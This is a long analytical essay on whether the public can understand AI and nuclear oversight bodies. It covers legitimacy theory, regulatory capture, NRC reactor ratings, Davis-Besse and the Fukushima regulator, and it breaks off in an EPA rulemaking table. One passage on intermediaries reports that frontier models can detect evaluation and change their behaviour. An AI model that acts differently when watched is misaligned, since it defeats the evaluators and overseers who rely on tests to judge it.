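# Public Understanding as a Design Requirement for AI Oversight Institutions

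## What it means for the public to understand an oversight body

Governments hand many technical decisions to specialist bodies. Nuclear regulators license reactors, central banks set interest rates, and drug agencies decide which medicines may go on sale. Several governments have recently set up offices to test or supervise advanced artificial intelligence (AI). These oversight institutions set, check or enforce rules on others under a public mandate. Most citizens could not do this work and do not follow it closely. Political theorists disagree about how much that matters. Some hold that an institution ordinary people cannot understand has a weak claim on their acceptance and is an easy target for the companies it supervises. Others hold that people need competent overseers and a dependable warning when something goes wrong, and that wider understanding is helpful but not essential.

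A rule can be public and precise and still be of little use to ordinary people. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Nobody has an everyday sense of that number, and people can't tell from it what might go wrong above the line. A speed limit is no more precise, but a driver knows what 50 kilometres an hour feels like, can read the speed off a dashboard, and can guess why the limit drops outside a school. An ordinary person can therefore use the speed limit to judge drivers and police.

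### Legibility, transparency and comprehension

Public legibility is the degree to which an ordinary citizen can find out and understand what an oversight institution does, why, and with what result. The political scientist James C. Scott made the word "legibility" familiar in *Seeing Like a State*, which describes how states simplify and codify local practices so that officials can rule a large population. Public legibility reverses the roles, with citizens trying to understand an institution. Scott's warning about simplification still applies. Officials who saw a forest as a stock of timber missed the food, shelter and medicines it also held, and a citizen who knows an agency only through one number may miss as much.

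Transparency means releasing information, whether or not anyone understands it, so an agency could publish every document it holds and still be understood by almost no one. In *Beyond Transparency*, a critique of how governments explain their algorithms, Pamuk argues that disclosure gives the public too much technical detail and too little of the background a layperson would need to interpret it.

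Comprehension is narrower than legibility. It covers what people can correctly answer or do after reading something, and researchers have to measure it with tests because people are poor judges of their own understanding. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, makes a related distinction between justified understanding and the mere feeling of it, and cites followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory as people who have only the feeling. A reader might score full marks on a test about a drug side effects leaflet and still not know which agency wrote it, or whether that agency can take a drug off the market. High comprehension of one document is therefore only partial evidence of legibility.

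*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), a study of the draft AI Act, argues that raw disclosure matters as well as clear explanation. It separates disclosure, in which outsiders see the documents, from communication, in which the party under scrutiny describes what the documents contain. In communication, that party decides what to reveal, and outsiders cannot check the account. The paper concedes that raw material is harder for most people to use, but argues that someone must be able to compare the simple version with the original. An agency that publishes clear summaries and hides the evidence may leave its readers feeling sure they understand it when their picture is false.

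### Two kinds of legitimacy, and three sources

An authority has perceived legitimacy when the people subject to it believe it is rightfully exercised, and normative legitimacy when it is in fact justified, whatever people believe. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) uses the concept of perceived legitimacy, which he takes from the political theorist David Beetham and the sociologist Max Weber. His main illustration is social media. The platforms gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but this did not settle who had the right to decide, and the public came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech.

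People can also see an authority as legitimate without good reason. Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that the outward forms of legality raised perceived legitimacy among respondents in China, even for online censorship and without independent courts or guarantees of rights. Cues about fair treatment, such as having a voice and being treated with respect, had a larger effect. Published rules and an orderly manner can win acceptance for an authority that may not deserve it, so a rise in public trust after an agency improves its communications proves little about the agency's merits.

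Political scientists commonly trace legitimacy to three sources. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from the public's say in decisions, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a fair, open and accountable process in between. An unelected regulator gets its input legitimacy mostly indirectly, through the legislature that created it and through public consultations, and it usually relies heavily on results.

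A safety regulator cannot easily earn public confidence through results, because its successes are accidents that do not happen. The public cannot see a meltdown that an inspector prevented, and a long period without accidents could reflect either good oversight or luck. Someone has to explain how the regulator's work made the difference. Procedure needs explaining too, since an open hearing adds little to public confidence if the audience cannot tell what the parties are arguing about. Abiri relies on the psychologist Tom Tyler, whose research on procedural justice found that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when authorities explain them intelligibly and show neutrality and respect. Tyler's best-known work concerned people's dealings with police and courts, and the effect may be weaker for nuclear inspectors or AI evaluators, whom most citizens will never meet.

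### Capture, and what would prove it

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence consistently shifts regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it strictly because they think observers diagnose capture far too easily. Their favourite cautionary example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, to a railroad president who wanted to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney advised keeping the Commission because it met the popular demand for supervision of the railroads while that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he expected it to come round to the industry's view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter for decades as proof that the Commission was captured, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves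 only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter predicted capture.

They ask for evidence of three things:

- an account of what the public interest requires, stated clearly enough that evidence or argument could refute it
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- action by the industry, with intent, that was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

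Motive alone is not enough, and neither is proof that firms profit from a rule, since a rule that serves the public may also suit some firms. Carpenter and Moss accept that so strict a standard will miss some real cases. They regard the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct US airline regulator, as the closest thing to a proven example, but even there the evidence of what the airlines did to cause the shift is insufficient.

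The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Writing in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, Carpenter suggests a workable substitute, the aims that a legislature has written into statute and courts have upheld. Accusations of capture are a less reliable guide. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* (2022), a study of 41 regulations and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups in the same rulemaking disagreed about whether industry had captured it, even when they used the same definition. The study argues that groups that don't get their way are quicker to allege capture.

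Capture also comes in degrees. In the weak form, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. In the strong form, the public would be better off scrapping the arrangement or replacing it entirely. Older theories focused on firms that used regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think that recent worries mostly concern what they call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Their volume discusses cultural capture, James Kwak's term for regulators who absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only where firms set out to shape the regulators' thinking and this harmed the public.

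### Two claims to test

Two empirical claims about public legibility follow from these definitions. The legitimacy claim is that people see an oversight body as less legitimate when they cannot understand it. The capture claim is that such a body more easily comes to serve the industry it oversees, because fewer outsiders can notice when it favors that industry. Nuclear safety, central banking, drug approval and food inspection provide five cases with long records for testing both claims, and AI oversight provides four recent ones.

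The legitimacy claim would be weakened if a body that hardly anyone could describe kept the public's confidence for decades, especially through a visible failure. It would also be weakened if an agency made itself much easier to understand and gained nothing. Acceptance might even fall, as in research Abiri cites, where disclosure that exposed dysfunction with no path to improvement reduced trust. The effect of clearer communication is hard to isolate, mainly because agencies tend to reform their communications after a crisis, when they are also changing much else. The most useful evidence comes from cases where legibility changed and performance stayed roughly the same, or where researchers tested what people had understood. General polls on AI regulation provide little evidence of either kind.

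Obscure agencies that stayed independent of industry would be evidence against the capture claim, as would well-understood agencies that industry captured. Better understanding would also not have helped if firms influenced an agency through campaign money or the promise of later jobs, and the public could see this but had no power to stop it. Cases in which an agency merely served industry well do not settle the question, for the reasons Carpenter and Moss give.

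Olney reasoned that a commission that reassured the public was worth more to the railroads than one the public despised. A captured body may have good reason to appear accessible, so evidence that people like and recognise an agency does not show that it is independent.

### The moral argument for publicity

Some philosophers would want oversight bodies to be understandable even if both empirical claims were false. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant proposed that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains that this test is hypothetical and purely negative, so a principle that fails it is unjust, but one that passes is not necessarily just. Kant's own examples also depend on whether publicity would defeat the actor's purpose, which makes the test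 less demanding for the powerful, since a ruler whom nobody can resist may announce harsh policies without putting them at risk.

The test applies to principles, so it still allows particular facts to be kept secret. US agencies sometimes refuse even to confirm that a document exists, arguing that a more specific answer would reveal its content. The rule that permits such refusals can still be public, with a procedure to check how it is used. Similarly, an AI evaluator could withhold test questions about biological weapons and still publish the rule it uses to decide what to withhold.

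In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly, and that this doctrine should itself stay fairly secret, partly because ordinary people might misapply a rule with complicated exceptions. Few officials today would defend the doctrine in those terms, but an agency that withholds a finding because it fears the public will misread it reasons similarly.

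In the twentieth century, John Rawls shifted attention to the reasons behind state coercion, arguing that citizens of differing outlooks must be able to reasonably accept them. Lazar thinks this asks for too little, because a decision may be justifiable even when nobody outside can tell how officials reached it or whether they had the authority to make it. Pamuk objects that theories of this type imagine an audience of idealised citizens, which leaves actual citizens with nothing to do except receive the justification.

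Lazar starts from the premise that power over other people needs justifying even when it is used well, because it threatens their liberty, their standing as equals and their collective self-government. The powerful must therefore follow proper procedures and be authorised by the people they govern. Neither condition can be met in secret, because people cannot hold officials to procedures they cannot check, and authorising power blindly is like consenting to something without knowing what it is. Lazar gives the example of a town that secretly deputises 100 litter constables by lottery and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish. Because there is no way to establish the constable's authority, the passer-by has no reason to treat the order as more than a stranger's demand. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to grant any authority at all.

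Those who govern must therefore be able to explain themselves, primarily to the whole political community and not only to the individuals a decision affects. Lazar's standard is that a "reasonably competent" citizen should be able to determine that power is being used properly and by the right people. Such a citizen does not need every technical detail, and officials do not need to explain every decision in advance if they can explain it on request. Lazar writes mainly about opaque computer systems, but the argument covers any high-stakes power to set and enforce norms, and regulators hold a great deal of that power.

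One objection is that most patients would prefer a treatment that works for unknown reasons to an inferior one that doctors can explain. Lazar replies that opacity is tolerable in medicine because trials can verify that a treatment works, patients have good grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients have aligned interests. This reply also suggests when obscurity might be tolerable in an oversight body. A drug regulator can cite clinical trials, but an overseer of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, has much less evidence to cite because some of the harms it exists to prevent are rare or have not yet occurred.

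Abiri turns the general argument into a design principle called familiarity, which requires that people be able to recognise, anticipate and navigate how they are governed. The principle draws on the work of Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, who found that each political community has its own trusted ways of testing and presenting public claims. An explanation that persuades people in one country may therefore fail to persuade people in another. Abiri recommends plain-language rulebooks, a stable vocabulary, a log of changes, and a short summary that links to deeper material, all kept in one predictable place. He thinks it matters more that people use the documents than that there are many of them.

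To pass the practical test of familiarity, ordinary people should be able to find the rules, understand what an AI tool is doing in their world, and foresee outcomes well enough to act. The speed limit passes easily, but the computing threshold passes only the first part, since anyone can look it up. The test needs some adjustment for oversight bodies because Abiri wrote it for systems that govern people directly. Citizens never have to comply with a rule on training compute, but they might complain, vote, or avoid a product. For that, they need to know which body is in charge, what it demands of companies, and what it would do if a company failed to meet those demands.

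### The case for relying on intermediaries

The main rival view holds that even this is more than citizens need, because they can leave the technical material to intermediaries (journalists, researchers, campaign groups, courts and legislators) as long as these are reliable and raise the alarm in time. In *Trust and Transparency*, one of her 2002 Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that transparency destroys secrecy but may do nothing to limit deception, and can even give people more ways to deceive the public. In the next lecture, she took the example of parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child. They cannot review the science themselves, so they need a way to tell trustworthy informants from untrustworthy ones. O'Neill thought that limiting deception would serve them better than grand ideals of openness.

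McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, gave political science its standard version of the idea. They were answering the complaint that the US Congress neglected its duty to supervise federal agencies. Congress relied mainly on "fire alarms", which are rules and procedures that let citizens and organised groups examine agency decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from courts, agencies or Congress itself. It did little "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators look for violations on their own initiative. Legislators could then spend their time on the problems that someone cared enough to report. This arrangement requires very little of the average voter. Busuioc and colleagues see journalists, academics and non-governmental organisations in the same role for AI, provided that they have access to original documents.

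Scholars dispute whether such arrangements keep experts in check. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up, and another that thinks legislative oversight is enough to prevent this. Much depends on who can raise the alarm. Hall and Miler (2008), building on McCubbins and Schwartz, describe those who raise it as disaffected interests, meaning groups hurt by an agency's decision. When an agency regulates an industry, the best-organised of these groups is often the industry itself. Legislators might then hear a great deal about rules that are too strict and almost nothing about rules that are too lax, in which case fire alarms would help the industry capture the agency.

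Pamuk further argues that experts who interpret technical disclosures gain power over both officials and the public, because they choose what to translate and how. In AI, these experts often work for the firms that build the systems. They are unelected and fall outside existing lines of accountability. Pamuk accepts that disclosure to experts is better than total opacity, but wants governments to supplement it with justifications of the whole system that the public can follow, covering why the system exists, what it aims to do, and who gains and loses from it. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, list conditions that outside challenge needs in order to work. Affected groups must be able to organise, power must be divided so that someone can act on a complaint, and challengers need information that does not come from the body they are challenging.

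Every fire-alarm scheme also assumes that somebody can detect the problem. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six arrangements for governing AI and finds that this assumption weakens as the systems become more capable. The COMPAS tool, which US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret, and a competent statistician with access could assess it. Recent frontier models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and even full access does not solve that problem. Rost was the only rater and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. If it holds, intermediaries may understand these systems little better than the public they serve.

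The intermediary view still requires some public understanding. A parent who relies on informants must tell a good one from a bad one, and a voter who hears an alarm must judge whether it is genuine. Both need to know something about what the overseer is supposed to do, and the dispute is largely about how much. Evidence for the intermediary view would be an oversight body that few citizens could describe, but whose mistakes journalists, courts or legislators caught and corrected before serious damage occurred.

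## US nuclear regulation, from closed expertise to colour-coded plant ratings

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) regulated American nuclear power until 1975. Few citizens could have described its work, though outsiders eventually exposed its mistakes. Congress created the AEC in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme, and the law kept much of its knowledge secret. In 1954 a new Atomic Energy Act opened the technology to private companies and required the AEC both to encourage a civilian nuclear industry and to protect the public from its reactors.

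The two jobs conflicted over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if a large pipe breaks and the coolant escapes, backup systems have to flood the core before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, most of the emergency water ran out through the break before reaching the simulated core. The AEC issued interim cooling standards in June 1971 and kept licensing plants. Local opponents challenged the standards in one licensing case after another, with technical help from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded by MIT academics. The AEC then moved the dispute into a single national hearing, which opened in January 1972 and ran into 1973.

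The hearing produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript, which very few ordinary citizens can have read. The hearing mattered because opponents could obtain internal documents and cross-examine the AEC's own experts. Several engineers from the AEC's laboratories and regulatory staff testified that nobody had shown the cooling systems would work as claimed. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the standards, lowering the maximum permitted temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

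Congress broke up the AEC in 1974, partly because of the cooling dispute and partly because the 1973 oil embargo had created demand for a single agency to run energy research. The AEC's regulatory staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and a new energy agency took over research and promotion. Because the dispute was only one of the causes, the AEC's end is weak evidence that a body loses acceptance when people cannot understand it. It is better evidence that intermediaries can scrutinise an agency on the public's behalf if they have access to documents and a forum where officials must answer.

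The AEC's secrecy and its double mandate to promote and regulate nuclear power did different kinds of damage. Secrecy kept bad news from people who might have acted on it. In the mid-1960s the AEC had its 1957 estimate of a worst-case reactor accident updated, got more alarming results, and released the material only in 1973, under threat of a freedom-of-information suit. The double mandate affected which safety problems the agency investigated. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the budget for safety research, and laboratory scientists complained that it underfunded work on existing plants and discouraged them from airing doubts. Publishing every document would not have supplied the missing tests, and a regulator with no promotional role could still have hidden the accident study, though it would have had less reason to.

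The break-up changed the formal mandate, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC.

In 1991 the NRC adopted its Principles of Good Regulation, which are independence, openness, efficiency, clarity and reliability. Under openness, nuclear regulation is "the public's business" and the agency must conduct it "publicly and candidly". Under clarity, agency positions should be "readily understood and easily applied". Plant operators apply those positions, so the principles call for public access to the NRC's work without clearly requiring that the public be able to follow it. The principles are also broad enough to support quite different policies. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, cited them in favour of changes that made the NRC's plant ratings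 more lenient.

### How a reactor gets its colour

The colour-coded ratings date from 2000, when the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process. According to *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, critics had found the previous scheme inconsistent, too subjective and not focused enough on the most important safety issues. The NRC's *ROP Framework* lists greater public confidence as one of the new scheme's four goals, alongside safety, efficiency and a lighter regulatory burden.

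Under the scheme, operators report quarterly performance indicators such as the number of unexpected shutdowns or the reliability of emergency pumps. NRC inspectors check those numbers and examine what the indicators do not cover. When they find a significant deficiency, they assess how much it matters for safety. Each indicator and finding then gets a colour, from green through white and yellow to red.

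The colours represent risk figures that would mean little to most people, just as an AI threshold of 10^25 computing operations would. For backup power and cooling systems, an indicator turns white when the added yearly chance of core damage exceeds one in a million, yellow at one in 100,000, and red at one in 10,000.

The indicator for "scrams", or rapid reactor shutdowns, is easier to follow. The score is the number of unplanned scrams over the past four quarters, scaled to 7,000 hours of operation, roughly what a typical plant runs in a year. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, a score is white above 3.0, yellow above 6.0 and red above 25.0. Suppose a reactor ran for 8,000 hours and had three unplanned scrams. Its score is 3 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or about 2.6, which is green. A fourth scram would raise the score to 3.5 and turn it white. It would take seven scrams to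 reach yellow and 29 to reach red. A reactor that ran for only 5,000 hours because of a long outage would score 4.2 with three scrams, which is white.

A table called the Action Matrix then turns the colours into a response. These are the rules in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the manual in force since May 2026:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
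| 1 | Only green results, or white findings that the operator identified itself | Standard inspections |
| 2 | Any other white results | Reviews the operator's analysis of the causes in an extra inspection; a manager discusses the problem with the operator, possibly by phone |
| 3 | One yellow result | Inspects more deeply; the regional head or a deputy meets the operator, normally in public |
| 4 | Two or more yellow results, or one red | Inspects broadly, including safety culture; the operator normally meets the commissioners within six months; the NRC may issue orders |
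| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the operator can or will protect the public | Orders the plant to shut down |

The NRC would place the reactor with four scrams in column 2. A resident who looked this up could learn what had happened and what the NRC would do next, which is most of what public legibility requires. Under the older system, the NRC relied more on fines, often imposed long after the violation, and the public had less basis for predicting its response.

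Some of the colours' meaning is still hard to guess. The line between green and white often marks unusual performance rather than a particular level of danger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process* explains that the NRC drew such lines so that 95% of reactors would have been on the green side in the past, and based the higher lines mainly on risk. The official descriptions of the colours have also become milder. *ROP Framework* describes a white finding as having "low to moderate" significance and a yellow one as "substantial", while in the 2026 manual white means low and yellow means moderate. An NRC (2026) notice attributes the new definitions to a change in enforcement policy.

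The website is another obstacle. The NRC's *Quarterly Performance Summary* presents results across seven areas of plant safety, with a legend of ten letter codes that include "GTG" for "greater than green" and "D" for "discrepant". The NRC also posts the statistics and inspection findings that produced the colours, so a campaign group can check the simple version against the evidence. Publishing one decision at several levels of detail for different audiences is called layered communication.

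Security is the exception. In 2004 the Commission decided to withhold specific security findings because they could help an attacker. The rule is public and the NRC explains it, so it does reasonably well on Kant's publicity test. But residents have to take the results largely on trust.

### What residents make of the ratings

Nobody appears to have published a survey or audit of whether people living near reactors use or understand the ratings. In the scheme's early years, the NRC invited comments on whether its material was in plain English, but people who answer a Federal Register notice are hardly typical, and their opinions don't show whether they understood the material. More recently, the NRC has gathered feedback at public meetings, and the Commission allowed staff to suspend some of their self-assessment work for 2024 and 2025. Public confidence is one of the scheme's official goals,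 yet it has run for 26 years without good evidence of whether the public understands it.

Even residents who understand the ratings might not learn much from them, because nearly every plant does well. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. Restaurant hygiene grades can have the same problem. High marks could reflect safe plants, lenient marking or both, and residents cannot tell which from the colours alone.

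The ratings have been more clearly useful to specialists. They gave one outside critic, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a way to judge the regulator as well as the plants. Its review of the scheme's first decade judged that neither the scheme nor its predecessor was effective overall, because plants spent too long in the poorer columns. But it praised the handling of Palo Verde in Arizona, where indicators and inspection findings signalled a decline and all three reactors then spent more than four years outside the top column.

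### The hole at Davis-Besse

The scheme's hardest test came in March 2002, two years after it began, when workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a deep cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick still held in the pressurised coolant there. The NRC's inspection team found that boric acid had leaked through cracked nozzles and corroded the steel undetected for an extended period. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the incident the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

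The NRC's view of Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, matters more than the plant's exact colour ratings, which critics remember as green. GAO found that the NRC considered FirstEnergy a good performer and so carried out fewer inspections and asked fewer questions. Inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion but had not recognised their importance. The NRC had also let the plant delay a shutdown needed to check for cracks. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the NRC issued a red rating, the most serious, and set up a special oversight panel only after the discovery of the damage.

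The indicators were badly suited to this kind of fault. One covers coolant leaks, but in its current form it counts only leakage that the operator has identified, and it turns white only when that leakage exceeds half the plant's permitted limit. It would not count a slow leak that nobody had traced. The scheme also depends on honest operators. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted giving the NRC false information about the condition of the reactor lid and agreed to pay $28 million.

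The NRC (2004) objected that GAO's draft lacked balance and rejected two of GAO's recommendations, but it accepted that its own oversight should have caught the problem. An NRC task force had already concluded that the agency's assessment of the plant did not consider all available information, and had made 51 recommendations. Clearer communication would not have helped residents, because someone who fully understood the ratings would have shared the regulator's mistake, perhaps with more confidence.

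It is harder to say whether Davis-Besse was also a case of capture. The NRC's inspector general reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay. The NRC's chairman disputed this. If the inspector general was right, the decision had shifted towards the company's interest, and the company had pressed for it. But one decision is not the consistent pattern that Carpenter and Moss require. The accusation came from an official inside the agency, in a public report, which would have been hard to imagine under the AEC.

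### Fewer inspections and gentler ratings

The NRC itself has been under pressure since 2025. That February, President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit significant draft rules for White House review. On 23 May, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to overhaul its regulations and to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to reduce "unnecessary burdens" and respond to "credible risks". In June, Trump dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause, although the statute lists inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. None of this would show up in a plant's colour ratings, from which people can learn a good deal about the reactors but little about whether the NRC is still independent.

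The rating rules changed soon afterwards. Under the old Action Matrix, three white results in one broad area, such as reactor safety, moved a plant into column 3. In *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process*, Gavrilas (2025), then the NRC's top staff official, proposed ending this rule and leaving white findings out of the matrix when the operator had identified the problem itself. Gavrilas argued that the second change would encourage operators to look for faults, but acknowledged that people might misread it as making such findings less significant. The Commission approved both changes in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

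Suppose the reactor in the earlier example, with its white scram score, also had two white inspection findings in the same area. Before 2026 it would have been in column 3, officially "degraded", and the head of the NRC's regional office would normally have met the operator in public. Now it would stay in column 2, where a phone call may be enough. If the operator had identified both deficiencies itself, the findings would not count at all. The NRC still follows up on each problem, but the public gets a weaker signal when problems accumulate.

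No plant had entered column 3 through accumulated white results since 2015, and both supporters and critics of the change relied on this fact. Gavrilas took it as a sign that dropping the rule would do little harm. Crowell, in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, replied that it might equally mean the rule was working, and voted to keep it. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026) shows that three of the five commissioners disapproved some part of the package. Anyone can read their reasons, whereas the doubts of the AEC's engineers became public only through a legal fight.

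In March 2026 the Commission cut inspections. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* puts the total reduction in standard inspection hours at 38%, including efficiencies from 2025 and proposed cuts to security inspections. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that part of the earlier saving came from telling inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks. In April the Commission approved security changes that use about half the previous resources, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*. Plant operators will now run the mock attacks that test their own defences, although Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) cites an NRC official as saying that the agency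 was not giving up all control. Most security results are secret, so the public is unlikely to notice if this goes badly.

The NRC has a substantive case for the cuts. Weaver points to fewer unplanned scrams, fewer events that might have led to an accident, and fewer findings above green since 2000, while standard inspections had stayed close to 2,000 hours per site each year. Congress had also asked for more efficient oversight in the 2024 ADVANCE Act. This complicates any charge of capture, because Carpenter suggests judging the public interest by what the legislature has written into statute. Gavrilas reported that nearly all the recommendations from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, matched feedback from the NRC's own staff. That could mean either that the industry was right or that the staff had come to think like the industry.

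The change most awkward for public understanding affects which problems inspectors write up. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) describes, for operators, new numerical thresholds that screen out minor issues earlier. Weaver expected fewer green findings in public inspection reports as a result. A resident who compares 2027 with 2025 may therefore see a cleaner record at a plant that has not improved. Fewer findings could also weaken the agency's own early warnings, because its manual sets a threshold of 20 related findings at a site in a year for recognising a pattern of human-performance problems. The Commission has asked staff to reconsider such thresholds.

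These changes are happening during a much larger rewrite of nuclear regulation. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that one proposed licensing rule runs to 553 pages. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) wrote to the NRC's chairman about 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, and questioned whether the agency had properly assessed their combined effect on safety, independent oversight and public confidence. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that the Commission had already ordered a review of the cumulative effects, due within 24 months of the final rules. The Commission also said that it could readjust the inspection programme if it observed a significant decline in safety, but it will have fewer inspection hours and fewer recorded findings from which to detect one.

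## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. The AEC had similarly combined both jobs in the United States. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office wrote guidelines and double-checked NISA's reviews. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at Fukushima Daiichi, a plant that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned and ran. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left the evacuation zones.

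Japan's parliament, the Diet, responded with the first independent investigation in its history. The ten members of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission and their staff conducted more than 900 hours of interviews and made over 2,000 requests for documents. The commission held all 19 of its meetings in public and streamed all but the first online. In its official Japanese report, *国会事故調 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), the commission judged the accident a man-made disaster and traced it to a regulator that the industry had captured.

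### How the industry came to lead its regulator

By 2006 both NISA and TEPCO understood that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level would cut off all its power. NISA knew that TEPCO was delaying a fix but gave no clear order. It gave one instruction about tsunami assumptions only orally and kept poor records. Neither organization published the revised assumptions.

NISA also tolerated delays in earthquake protection. In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its seismic guideline, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against it but treated the checks as voluntary. TEPCO promised a final report by June 2009 but let its internal deadline slip to January 2016. Both NISA and TEPCO knew that the plant needed reinforcing to meet the new guideline, yet TEPCO had done none of this work on reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck.

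In 1993, the Nuclear Safety Commission concluded that plants did not need to prepare for a long loss of alternating-current power, which later happened at Fukushima. It had asked the operators to write the justification for that conclusion, which was the plainest evidence the investigators found of the regulator's dependence on them.

According to the investigation, TEPCO feared that new rules would keep its reactors idle and help residents who were suing to close them, so it lobbied against such rules through its industry association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies. The regulators had several reasons to give way. They had less expertise than the operators, they did not want to lose lawsuits over plants they had already declared safe, and NISA was part of METI. The investigators described TEPCO's advantage in information as a weapon and concluded that regulator and regulated had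 in effect reversed roles.

Officials also moved between NISA and the parts of METI that promoted nuclear power, and some senior bureaucrats later took jobs with power companies. Toru Ishida, a former head of METI's energy agency, became an adviser to TEPCO a few months after leaving the government. The Washington Times (2011) compared the relationship to a revolving door and described the government's policy as trusting TEPCO without checking.

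The Japanese case comes closer than Davis-Besse to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The investigators described a pattern that lasted for years, identified protections that the public should have had, and documented lobbying intended to delay them. The evidence is weakest on causation, because regulators who feared losing lawsuits had their own reason to defend old decisions and might have delayed even without industry pressure.

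The investigation's English summary for foreign readers shows how a simpler version can go wrong. It blames NISA for the 1993 request to the operators, whereas the Japanese text names the Nuclear Safety Commission. The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission warned in the summary that only the Japanese version was official. The chairman's English preface called the accident a disaster "Made in Japan" and blamed habits such as reflexive obedience, while the Japanese preface put more weight on institutions. Layered communication is supposed to give every audience the same analysis, but English and Japanese readers got somewhat different accounts of who was at fault.

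### How obscurity could help an industry

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that an industry can gain control of regulation partly through sheer volume of information. *Comments on Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Learner, 2011) summarises her argument that too much information keeps the public out, hides what matters most and slows rulemaking. An agency then hears mainly from firms, because few others have the resources to read it all.

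*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) tested part of this on 90 rules that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued between 1994 and 2009. Each rule limited toxic air pollution from a particular industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. Law students counted the contacts with companies, states and public-interest groups in the agency's records. They also classified the changes the EPA made between the proposed and final versions of each rule.

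| Average per rule | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the EPA published a proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Formal comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

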